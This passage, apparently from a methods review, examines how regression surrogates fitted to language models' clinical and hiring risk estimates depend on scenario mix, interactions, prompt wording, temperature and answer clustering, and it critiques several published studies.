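E[f\mid a=1]-E[f\mid a=0] &= \big(6+16\,P(b=1)\big)-\big(2+4\,P(b=1)\big)\\
&= 4+12\,P(b=1)
\end{aligned}$$

For the same language model, the coefficient is 10 if half of the invented patients have kidney disease, 4.6 if 5% do, and 4.1 if 1.0% do, which is the share in UK Biobank.

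Researchers can't detect this problem from R². When diabetes is present in half of the scenarios, R² is 0.85 whether kidney disease is present in half of them or in 5%. Two researchers who each used one of these sets of scenarios could report equally good fits to the same language model, but one would find an effect of diabetes more than twice as large as the other's.

Han and colleagues write that, in a large enough dataset, the proportion of cases in each category "should not influence the regression coefficients". This is correct if the inputs don't interact. Without the term $12ab$, the coefficient of diabetes in the example would be 4 for any mix. The interaction makes the statement false, even for a large dataset. Adding more scenarios with an even split makes the estimate of 10 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 4.6.

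Their own lung experiment is a counterexample. GPT-4 lowered its estimate of forced vital capacity for Black patients by 0.013 litres for men and 0.162 litres for women. A single formula for both sexes, without an interaction between race and sex, would have given a race coefficient of about −0.09 litres with equal numbers of men and women, and about −0.15 with nine women for every man. Fitting the sexes separately kept the ratio of men to women from affecting the result, but the heart disease experiment had no similar safeguard for the medical conditions.

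An even split is still a sensible choice, because it gives the most precise estimate of a yes/no variable's effect for a given number of scenarios. But the coefficient then describes a population in which each condition is present in half of the patients.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) showed in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the coefficients of a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is not linear in those inputs. The relation may be nonlinear because of an omitted interaction or because it curves. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates the second case with a single input, showing that the best straight line through a curve has a different slope when the data come from a different part of the curve. If a language model's risk estimates climb more steeply after age 60, a researcher who simulates patients aged 40 to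 60 will get a smaller age coefficient than one who simulates patients aged 60 to 80.

Buja and colleagues conclude that studies using the same variables and type of formula can report different coefficients without contradicting each other. They also conclude that a formula tends to fit better over a narrow range of inputs, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. A researcher can therefore raise R² by simulating a less varied set of patients, without learning anything more about the language model.

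*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression as well specified if its coefficients don't change with the distribution of the inputs. A researcher can therefore test a formula without new queries by giving some of the existing scenarios less weight, such as those with kidney disease, and fitting the formula again. If the other coefficients move by more than chance would explain, the formula is missing a curve or an interaction. Anyone could run this test on the answers that Han and colleagues published.

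### What implausible combinations do to the result

Independent draws remove the correlations between inputs, but they also produce patients whom a doctor would rarely or never meet. The heart disease scenarios included six yes/no medical history items: diabetes, treatment for high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, atrial fibrillation, chronic kidney disease and a family history of heart disease. Invented patients had an average of three of the six, compared with 0.8 for UK Biobank participants. One in eight invented patients had diabetes, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease together, although these conditions affected 4.5%, 1.2% and 1.0% of UK Biobank participants, respectively.

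The coefficients are therefore averages over a very sick population. The diabetes coefficient is too high for an ordinary patient if the language model adds more points for diabetes when a patient has other illnesses, and too low if the model's estimates level off when the risk is already high.

Drawing each variable independently can also produce contradictory scenarios. A patient "without chronic kidney disease" may have a creatinine level that indicates severe kidney disease, and a patient "without diabetes" may have blood sugar in the diabetic range. The language model still returns a number, and the regression treats it like any other answer, even though that number may depend on how the model handles the contradiction.

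Social scientists have studied this problem in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between profiles, such as two political candidates, whose features are randomly assigned. Researchers usually report the average effect of changing one feature. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this effect as an average over the joint distribution of all the other features. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed used designs in which all values of each feature were equally likely.

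De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of invented candidates. In the original analysis, being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.71 to 1.48). But two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, positions held by only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators. When the profiles were weighted to match the real Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. For presidential candidates, the new weights changed little, because gender hardly interacted with the other features.

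The two coefficients differ only when the feature interacts with others and the experimental mix differs from the mix of interest. In the diabetes example, the interaction is 12 and the shares of kidney disease are 0.50 and 0.05, so the coefficients differ by $12\times(0.50-0.05)$, or 5.4.

De la Cuesta and colleagues propose two remedies. A researcher can draw scenarios from the population of interest, or keep the even mix, fit the interactions, and average the effects using that population's shares as weights. With reweighting, one set of answers from a language model can serve several populations, such as a heart clinic and a general practice. But it gives less precise estimates and corrects only for the interactions that the researcher included. Deleting the most absurd profiles isn't enough, because the remaining mix can still be far from the real one.

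An even mix can make sense when testing a model for safety, since the researcher may care about rare patients as much as common ones. The researcher should then report the mix with the coefficients and not present the coefficients as the effect for a typical patient.

### A full factorial study of hiring

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, January 2026) reports how Gemini 2.0 Flash rates freelance software developers. The researchers work for Malt, a French freelance marketplace that was using the model. They adapted the labour economics method of sending employers invented CVs that differ in details such as the applicant's name.

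The 10,800 simulated profiles were built from values found in real ones. They varied in programming skills, experience (one, five or nine years), daily rate (five levels from €300 to €500), reputation on the platform, education, past employers, working preferences and first name (suggesting a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man). Each profile was paired with 16 project descriptions, which differed in the recruiter's first name, company size, whether the job was remote and whether it was full-time. Every project asked for five years of experience and offered €400 a day.

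This made 172,800 pairs. For each pair, Gemini rated the chance of hiring from 0 to 10 three times, and the researchers used the mean. However, the values they list multiply out to 21,600 profiles, twice the number they report.

Hoffmann and colleagues prevented some impossible combinations by merging variables. A freelancer with no completed projects can't have a client rating or a quality badge, so they combined projects, ratings and badges into one reputation variable with five possible states. They left out Arabic women's names because such profiles were very rare in this market, so they couldn't test whether the effect of a woman's name depends on ethnicity.

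A weighted sum of the candidates' features predicted Gemini's scores with an R² of 0.90. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up curves and interactions, reached 0.93 on the same data. In this setting, Gemini's scores were therefore close to a simple sum. The table gives the main coefficients, relative to a European man with a master's degree who matched the project in every respect and had a strong reputation. The average score over all pairs was 6.5.

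| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distantly related skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Only one completed project | −0.56 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
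| Nine years of experience | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

Gemini gave lower scores to both cheap and expensive candidates, and some of its written justifications mentioned that a low rate might indicate limited experience. The researchers found this pattern because they gave each rate its own coefficient. With a single linear term for price, the two penalties could have offset each other and produced a coefficient close to zero, as if price didn't matter.

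They then added interactions between each feature and the candidate's group. An Arabic man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than an equally well-matched European man. The penalty for inexperience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic men, and the penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 points larger. These differences nearly cancel out over the full set of profiles, which is why the average effect of an Arabic name was only 0.001. For a client choosing among well-matched candidates, the effect would be −0.026, so the mix of scenarios here determines even the sign. Both effects are tiny, though, since 0.026 points on this scale is about a quarter of a percentage point in the estimated chance of being hired.

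Being a woman made almost no difference when everything matched. Gemini penalised women more for low rates and for experience in another industry, and less for high rates, inexperience and having only a bachelor's degree. Candidates with a bachelor's degree, whatever their group, lost almost 0.10 points when everything else matched, but inexperience lowered their scores by 0.066 points less than it did for candidates with a master's degree.

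Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That wording is too strong. The reduction of 0.071 points for Arabic men is only 3% of the inexperience penalty, and with 172,800 pairs even very small differences become statistically significant. They also conclude that the model penalizes minority candidates more for a partial skill match, but they estimate that the penalty for distantly related skills is 0.019 points smaller for Arabic men.

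The project descriptions changed the weights too. Gemini was stricter about experience and price when a large company was hiring, and it gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation when the job was remote. Women and Arabic men also scored slightly lower for remote jobs. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

Two further experiments varied conditions that the main study had held fixed. When Gemini ranked three candidates against each other, skills became by far the most important feature, and names and education gained weight. When the researchers replaced the developers with writers of search-engine-friendly web content, a weighted sum still fitted well (R² of 0.865), but women scored significantly lower than men on average. Although the main study covered 172,800 combinations, its finding of no average gender gap applies to developers whom Gemini scored one by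 one.

### A one-factor-at-a-time study of preeclampsia

Preeclampsia is a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure, often with signs of organ damage. Doctors can estimate a woman's risk at 11 to 13 weeks with the Fetal Medicine Foundation (FMF) model, a validated model that combines her medical history with blood tests and other measurements. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* (Cristofor, Onicescu et al., July 2026) compared eight language models with the FMF model.

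They started from one low-risk pregnancy, with median measurements and the safest category for everything else. They then changed one of 16 risk factors at a time, which gave 129 scenarios. For continuous factors, they used values from the 1st to the 99th percentile and some clinically important extremes. They wrote each scenario as a short description and asked the language model for the probability of preeclampsia that would require delivery before 37 weeks. They also ran the 129 scenarios through the FMF model.

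Before fitting the surrogates, the researchers converted each probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which has no upper or lower limit. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 10% to 18% are about the same distance on this scale, because both roughly double the odds. The researchers fitted a local surrogate based on LIME to each language model and another to the FMF model. Each surrogate used 22 predictors, because some factors have several categories. They could then compare each language model's coefficients directly with the FMF coefficients.

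The three largest coefficients in the FMF surrogate, in magnitude, were for average arterial blood pressure (0.85), placental growth factor, a blood protein that is low when the placenta develops poorly (−0.41), and an earlier pregnancy without preeclampsia (−0.39).

Cristofor and colleagues measured agreement in several ways. The simplest measure is how many of the 22 coefficients have the same sign as in the FMF surrogate. The rank correlation compares the order of the coefficients, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation compares their pattern but ignores a difference in overall scale. To compare actual sizes, they used an R² for the coefficients:

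$$R^2_{\text{coef}} = 1-\frac{\sum_j (r_j-m_j)^2}{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_j$ is the FMF coefficient for predictor $j$, $m_j$ is the language model's coefficient, and $\bar r$ is the mean FMF coefficient. This measure is negative when the language model's coefficients are further from the FMF coefficients than $\bar r$ is. It differs from a surrogate's R², which compares the surrogate's output with the target's answers.

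| | Same sign (of 22) | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | R² for coefficients | Shared among the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 7 |
| GPT | 20 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 19 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Gemini | 16 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 5 |
| Copilot | 17 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Meta | 17 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 4 |
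| Grok | 17 | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.37 | 3 |

Agreement in sign ranged from 50% for Mistral to 91% for GPT. Random guessing would match 16 or more of the 22 signs only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results of seven of the eight models. Mistral matched 11 signs, the average for random guessing, but its correlation was clearly positive because its wrong signs were mostly on small coefficients. Counting signs treats all factors as equally important, so a model can match many signs and still make a serious error. Gemini matched 16 but gave almost no weight to arterial blood pressure, the strongest predictor in the FMF model.

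Agreement in size was much weaker. The best R² for the coefficients was only 0.59, and Meta's was 0.04 despite a Pearson correlation of 0.58. Several models' estimates changed less than the FMF model's. Cristofor and colleagues suggest that this could come from cautious probabilities or how the models interpreted the prompt, and does not necessarily mean that the models lack the medical association.

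They also combined five of their measures into a fidelity score, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. Fidelity here means agreement between a language model and a medical reference, not how well a surrogate reproduces its target. The scores make this agreement look stronger than it is, because the researchers rescaled the measures before adding them so that a correlation of zero gets half the maximum score. With their weights, coefficients unrelated to the FMF model would still score about 0.44. The researchers describe the score as exploratory, and the separate measures are more informative.

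The design limits the results to women who resemble the reference case. In the diabetes example, a surrogate fitted around a patient with neither condition predicts 10 for a patient with both, but the language model would return 22. The preeclampsia scenarios also can't show how a language model handles a case with both chronic hypertension and diabetes, though doctors often see patients with several risk factors. The researchers acknowledge this but did not repeat the analysis from a higher-risk reference case.

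Changing one factor at a time doesn't guarantee plausible patients either. The description template included the time since the last pregnancy and the week in which it ended. Unless the researchers removed those details for women who had never given birth, some descriptions were contradictory.

It is also unclear which model versions they tested. They list GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among others, but date all the queries to October 2025, before those three were released.

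The researchers submitted each scenario once through the models' public websites, using default settings. With so few scenarios, one unusual answer can greatly affect the results. Chronic hypertension is either present or absent, so only one scenario in this design differs from the reference case on that factor. Each model's coefficient for hypertension depends heavily on that one answer, and the study has no data on how much the answer would change if the scenario were submitted again.

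## Putting the scenarios to the model and recording its answers

Choices about how to write the prompts and record the answers can change the surrogate model's coefficients as much as the mix of scenarios does.

### Writing the prompt

Han and colleagues wrote each heart disease scenario as one long phrase. Their example begins "64 year old female, without diabetes, without hypertension, with dyslipidemia" and then gives blood test results, blood pressure and body measurements, with units. It names the conditions the patient does not have, since omitting them would leave it unclear whether the patient had them.

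The prompt's wording has to match the variable's name. One input in the table of heart disease coefficients is "anti-hypertensive treatment", but the example prompt mentions only hypertension. If the other prompts did the same, GPT-4's coefficient of 9.0 points measures the effect of the diagnosis rather than the treatment.

A list is the main alternative to a sentence. *LLM4CKD* (2026), on screening for kidney disease, uses both, with entries such as "History of diabetes: No" in the list version. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026) uses lists because earlier research found that they keep the features apart and work about as well as sentences.

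The order of the facts can also affect the answers. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a study of appendicitis in children, found that language models' accuracy changed when the sentences of a clinical description were reordered, with the facts unchanged. *The Power of Order* (2026) found that randomly shuffling the rows and columns of a table sometimes made answers worse. If diabetes always comes first and C-reactive protein always comes near the end, the researcher can't separate the effect of each variable from the effect of its position. Shuffling the order for every scenario solves this without adding queries.

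### Getting a number back

The heart disease prompt included an instruction to add nothing else and ended with the template "Risk percentage=". A program then used a regular expression, a search pattern for text, to find the digits after the equals sign. Without a fixed template, a poorly written pattern could extract the 10 from "the 10-year risk is 12%", so it's worth saving the full text of every reply.

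This format leaves no room for written reasoning. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt for reasoning followed by a line such as "Forecast: 40%". Including the reasoning makes replies longer and more expensive, and it may change the number.

Researchers should decide in advance what to do with unusable replies. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, planned to check and resubmit any that were missing, duplicated, refused, malformed or out of range, but none occurred. Resubmitting makes sense for a formatting error, but a refusal is part of the model's behaviour. If a model refuses mostly when patients are very ill, dropping the refusals leaves a surrogate fitted mainly to answers about healthier patients. Researchers can instead record each refusal and test whether the input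 variables predict it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) records the share of readable replies for each combination of model, dataset and prompt.

### Separate calls to a fixed version

Han and colleagues sent each prompt in a separate API call. In a continuing conversation, the model also receives the previous scenarios and its answers to them, so its estimate for one patient can depend on earlier patients.

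Asking for several estimates in one reply causes a similar problem. Some prompts in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) require five different estimates in rising or falling order, so the estimates aren't independent measurements. The order of different questions also matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave substantially different probabilities depending on which ones they estimated first.

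The model also has to stay the same throughout. Han and colleagues used dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which a provider keeps unchanged until it withdraws them. A name without a date is less safe. During the work on *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If that happened halfway through a run of 20,000 scenarios, the surrogate would describe a mixture of two models.

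Consumer websites give researchers less control than an API. Kuo and colleagues used the ChatGPT website and acknowledge that it did not show the exact model version or all the settings. The preeclampsia study had the same weakness. A website is still the right place to collect answers when studying what ordinary users receive.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (a word or fragment of a word). The model computes a score $s_i$ for every possible next token, and the probability of choosing token $i$ is

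$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Low values favour the likeliest token, and a setting of zero means always taking it.

Temperature can change the average answer as well as the spread. Suppose that at $T=1$ a model answers "10" with probability 0.6 and "20" with probability 0.4, each as a single token. The average answer is 14. At $T=0.5$ the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 and the average falls to 13.1, while at $T=0$ the model always answers "10".

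Han and colleagues tested six temperatures with GPT-4 before the heart disease experiment. They fitted a surrogate at each temperature and applied it to the UK Biobank participants.

| Temperature | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid replies, % | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Surrogate's mean risk, % | 13.7 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 |

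The rise in mean risk fits the example if GPT-4's less likely answers tended to be the higher ones. Han and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.0 because it gave the most valid replies, the mean closest to the actual rate of heart attacks and strokes (6.4%), and the best ranking of participants by risk. But the ranking scores differed by less than 0.0002, and closeness to the actual rate measures accuracy, not fidelity. The temperature at which people will use the model would be a better choice.

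A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, asked GPT-4 five times about each of 2,000 real people. The standard deviation of a person's five answers averaged 8.7% of their mean at a temperature of zero and 29% at 1.0.

### The cost of querying

The heart disease experiment used 20,000 scenarios, ten answers to each and three models, which makes 600,000 calls. At one second per call, making them one after another would take 167 hours, or about a week. The median call took 1.0 seconds for GPT-4, 1.8 for Claude and 0.8 for Gemini. At those speeds, the 200,000 calls to each model would take 2.4, 4.2 and 1.8 days. Sending many calls at once, within the provider's limits, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill, because providers charge by the length of each prompt and reply.

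Ten answers per scenario is not the best use of that budget. Let $n$ be the number of scenarios and $r$ the number of answers to each, so that the total is $N=nr$ calls. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the model's average answers around the fitted formula, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeated answers to the same scenario. The variance of a coefficient is then proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2/r}{n}=\frac{r\,\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}{N}$$

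For a fixed $N$, this is smallest when $r=1$. Asking about 200,000 patients once each would therefore have given more precise coefficients than asking about 20,000 patients ten times each, since ten answers about one patient are not ten independent cases. The researcher still needs to repeat a few hundred scenarios to estimate $\sigma_r^2$. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends repeating runs until the estimate reaches a precision chosen in advance or the money runs out, instead of fixing the number of runs.

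### Recording token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text. The researcher can then ask a yes/no question, such as whether the patient will have a heart attack within ten years, and record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", including variants such as "yes". Their log-odds are

$$\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})=s_{\text{Yes}}-s_{\text{No}}$$

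at a temperature of 1. The sum in the denominator of the temperature formula cancels, so the researcher doesn't need the probabilities of all the other tokens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, point out that this difference is also a linear function of the model's final internal state.

A rounded percentage discards much of this information. A model might answer "10%" for systolic blood pressures of both 130 and 135, while its log-odds move from −2.20 to −2.15. From the percentages alone, blood pressure would seem to have no effect here. The log-odds also show from one call how close the model was to giving the other answer, which would otherwise take many calls to estimate.

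The probability that the model outputs "Yes" isn't the same as the risk it would output if prompted for a percentage, so a surrogate fitted to one doesn't explain the other. The researcher should also record how much probability went to tokens other than the two answers. Token probabilities are often unavailable. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs don't return them.

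### Streaking

In their 2024 study, Han and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's risk estimates clustered at values such as 10 and 20. They called this "streaking", after the narrow bands in their scatterplots. It was worse at low temperatures and when they used one answer per person instead of the average of five. They chose a temperature of 0.4 for that study partly to reduce streaking. For the surrogates, they went back to 0.0 with the same version of GPT-4, and the estimates for kidneys and lungs clustered again.

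A regression formula smooths out the clusters because its output changes slightly with any small change in age or blood pressure. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage, since patients who all received "10%" from the language model can get different estimates from the formula, which allows a finer ranking. The formula also always gives the same answer for the same patient.

These are good reasons to prefer the formula for predicting risk, but as an explanation it leaves out the clustering in GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's formula adds 0.08 points of risk for each unit of systolic blood pressure, so a rise of 5 units adds 0.4 points. A doctor who gives GPT-4 both versions of the patient may see no change in its answer, or a jump to the next cluster. The 2024 study used 20% as its cut-off for high risk, so a cluster at exactly 20% can fall in either risk group, depending on how the researcher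 treats the boundary.

This kind of rounding need not distort the coefficients much. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, the error for one patient is at most 2.5 points, and over thousands of varied patients the errors mostly cancel. The clusters may also convey uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use round numbers to signal that they are unsure of the exact value, and a model trained on human text might do the same. Or the clusters may reflect numerical tendencies unrelated to medicine. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions almost never chose a multiple of 10 when picking a number freely, whereas models without that training did so about as often as chance would predict.

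Smoothing can also hide switching between equations, as three example replies from Han and colleagues' kidney experiment suggest. For a 58-year-old white woman with a creatinine of 0.8, the replies were 81.53, 85.35 and 81.27. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives 85.35. The 2009 equation gives 81.27 if the age factor is 0.993, as many references print it, and 81.53 in a common version for women that also rounds 141 × 1.018 to 144. Random scatter around a single estimate is very unlikely to match three versions of published equations to the second decimal place. Han and colleagues don't say whether one model gave all three replies. But if a model switches between equations, a single fitted formula blends them into one that the model may never use. A histogram of the raw answers, printed beside the surrogate's estimates, would at least reveal any clusters around different equations' results.

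### How much the prompt changes the answers

Kuo and colleagues compared four ways of asking ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) to predict deaths among 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. Each prompt contained the same 18 clinical variables. One version asked only the question, another added example patients, a third asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth did both. For comparison, they used a conventional machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of 1,016 other patients.

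| | AUC | Deaths predicted at a 50% cut-off | Survivors wrongly predicted to die | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.874 | 96.5% | 44.0% | 0.86 |
| Example patients | 0.861 | 98.8% | 62.0% | 0.86 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 89.5% | 35.1% | 0.88 |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 89.5% | 32.9% | 0.74 |
| Conventional model | 0.913 | 58.1% | 4.9% | 0.16 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It hardly changed between prompts, so ChatGPT separated deaths from survivals about equally well each time, but the overall level of its risk estimates changed a great deal. With example patients, it put about 300 of the 435 patients above the cut-off, and with examples and reasoning about 190. A shift like this would change at least the intercept of a surrogate. Kuo and colleagues did not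 fit one, so their results don't show whether the coefficients would change too.

They also asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 variables by importance. The rankings varied with the prompt, and their correlation with the variables' importance in the conventional model ranged from 0.32 to 0.47. With only 18 variables, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT consistently ranked patients' motor responses high, although they were among the least important variables in the conventional model.

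The design makes it hard to tell how much of the variation came from the wording. All the example patients had died, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have pushed the estimates up. They also submitted all 435 patients in one batch, so each estimate could depend on the other patients in the batch. Because they ran each prompt only once, they can't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs.

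In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models for the hospitalisation risk of 50 invented psychiatric patients. They used four prompts, added as many as 50 irrelevant facts such as eye colour, and repeated each query to get five answers per condition. For each model, they fitted a regression with a term for each prompt and an interaction between the prompt and the number of irrelevant facts. Compared with the neutral prompt, a "logical" prompt changed the size of the shift in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, how fast the shift grew as facts were added. But the logical prompt also included an instruction that the contributions of the features must add up exactly, so it changed the task as well as the tone.

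The answer format can change the size of an effect even in recent models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far one new sentence moved a model's probability for a hypothesis, which is the kind of change a coefficient measures. It tested 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15, but it also shrank the movement by as much as 13.7 points.

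Han and colleagues argue that their approach has "minimal reliance on prompt formulations", but they describe only one template for each outcome, and their own results cast doubt on this claim. When they fitted GPT-4 surrogates for heart disease with eight risk factors instead of 20, the effect of being male rose from 6.2 points to 13.5, while that of diabetes fell from 14.6 to 10.8. Because the researchers drew these inputs independently, dropping the other variables only from the regression would have left both coefficients almost unchanged. GPT-4 must therefore have given different answers when the prompt contained fewer facts.

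### How many versions of the prompt to use

There is no reliable rule for picking one good wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts for scoring texts and found no feature of the wording, such as length or layout, that consistently increased agreement between models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends treating a model's answers as a distribution over equivalent wordings, which means sampling several wordings.

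*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure, has a good design for testing the effect of prompt wording. Two people each wrote six prompts before seeing any answers. For one small model, the results ranged from 22.2 points below the standard prompt to 8.3 points above it. The new prompts averaged 13 to 29 points below the standard one, depending on the model, so the standard wording was not typical.

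Five versions are enough to show that a result is fragile but not to measure how fragile it is. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the fifth paraphrase was still producing new answers. If coefficients are roughly normally distributed across prompts, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate based on five prompts. With ten, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times. A reasonable target for a study that reports coefficients as properties of a model is therefore about ten versions, written by at least two people and fixed in advance.

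A researcher can test ten versions without making more calls. Each of the 20,000 scenarios is assigned to one version at random, giving 2,000 per version, and a separate surrogate is fitted to each version. The confidence intervals become about three times as wide. For GPT-4's race multiplier in the kidney experiment, the interval would be roughly 1.14 to 1.17 instead of 1.149 to 1.158, which is still precise enough to detect the adjustment.

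The researcher should then report each coefficient's average, standard deviation and range across the prompts. If the race multiplier had a standard deviation of 0.05 across ten prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its average would be plus or minus 0.036. That is about eight times as wide as the published interval, which accounts for variation between scenarios but not between wordings.

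## Fitting the surrogate and reading its coefficients

Fitting a regression to 200,000 answers takes seconds, but interpreting the coefficients takes longer because each one depends on the units of its input, the form of the equation and what else was in the prompt. The heart disease experiment by Han and colleagues is a good example to work through, since they published enough detail for anyone to redo the arithmetic.

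### The heart disease formulas

The experiment used 20 established risk factors: age, sex, smoking, six medical history items and eleven measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Han and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each model's answers about the 20,000 invented patients:

$$g = b_0 + b_1\cdot\text{age} + b_2\cdot\text{male} + b_3\cdot\text{diabetes} + \dots$$

Smoking has three categories, so it needs two coefficients, one for ex-smokers and one for current smokers, each measured against non-smokers. In total, the surrogate has 21 coefficients and an intercept.

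The formula had to exclude total cholesterol because the researchers had calculated it as HDL plus LDL plus a fifth of triglycerides. If all four were included, one could add 1 to the coefficient for total cholesterol, subtract 1 from those for HDL and LDL and 0.2 from that for triglycerides, and get the same outputs. The regression therefore could not determine a unique set of coefficients.

The table shows some of the coefficients from these fits (R² of 0.683 to 0.876), in percentage points of risk.

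| Input | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of age | 0.784 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Male | 6.24 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Diabetes | 14.56 | 8.34 | 4.90 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.36 | 4.96 | 5.34 |
| Current smoker, compared with non-smoker | 5.42 | 6.06 | 2.56 |
| Systolic blood pressure, per mmHg | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Waist-hip ratio, per 1.0 | 0.426 | 3.948 | −0.313 |
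| Uric acid, per mg/dL | 0.035 | 0.053 | −0.046 |

The disagreement over diabetes is large enough to matter to a patient. GPT-4 added almost ten points more than Gemini did, and US guidelines recommend statins for people whose total risk is above 7.5%.

All three models also responded more to the name of a disease than to the blood test for it. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and a rise from 5.5% to 8.5% takes a patient from normal to clearly diabetic. In GPT-4's formula, that rise adds 1.5 points, while the words "with diabetes" add 14.6. A rise in creatinine from 0.8 to 2.0 adds 1.4 points, compared with 12.4 for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. The blood tests may have counted for little because the prompt had already given the diagnosis. Independent sampling also produces contradictory scenarios, which may have affected these coefficients.

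### Units

Han and colleagues point out that the coefficient for waist-hip ratio is 9.3 times larger for Claude than for GPT-4. The ratio is waist circumference divided by hip circumference, and its coefficient gives the effect of raising it by 1.0. No person's ratio could rise by that much. The middle half of the UK Biobank participants had ratios between 0.80 and 0.93.

Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's interquartile range gives a more useful comparison. Han and colleagues don't report these products, but readers can calculate them from the published figures.

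| Input | Middle half of UK Biobank | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 to 63 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124.5 to 149.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Waist-hip ratio | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Uric acid | 4.2 to 6.0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

Claude's estimate changes by about 0.5 percentage points across this range of waist-hip ratios, and GPT-4's changes by about 0.05. Claude's effect is 9.3 times as large, but both effects are too small to change anyone's treatment. In Claude's formula, blood pressure has a much smaller coefficient than waist-hip ratio but nearly five times the effect.

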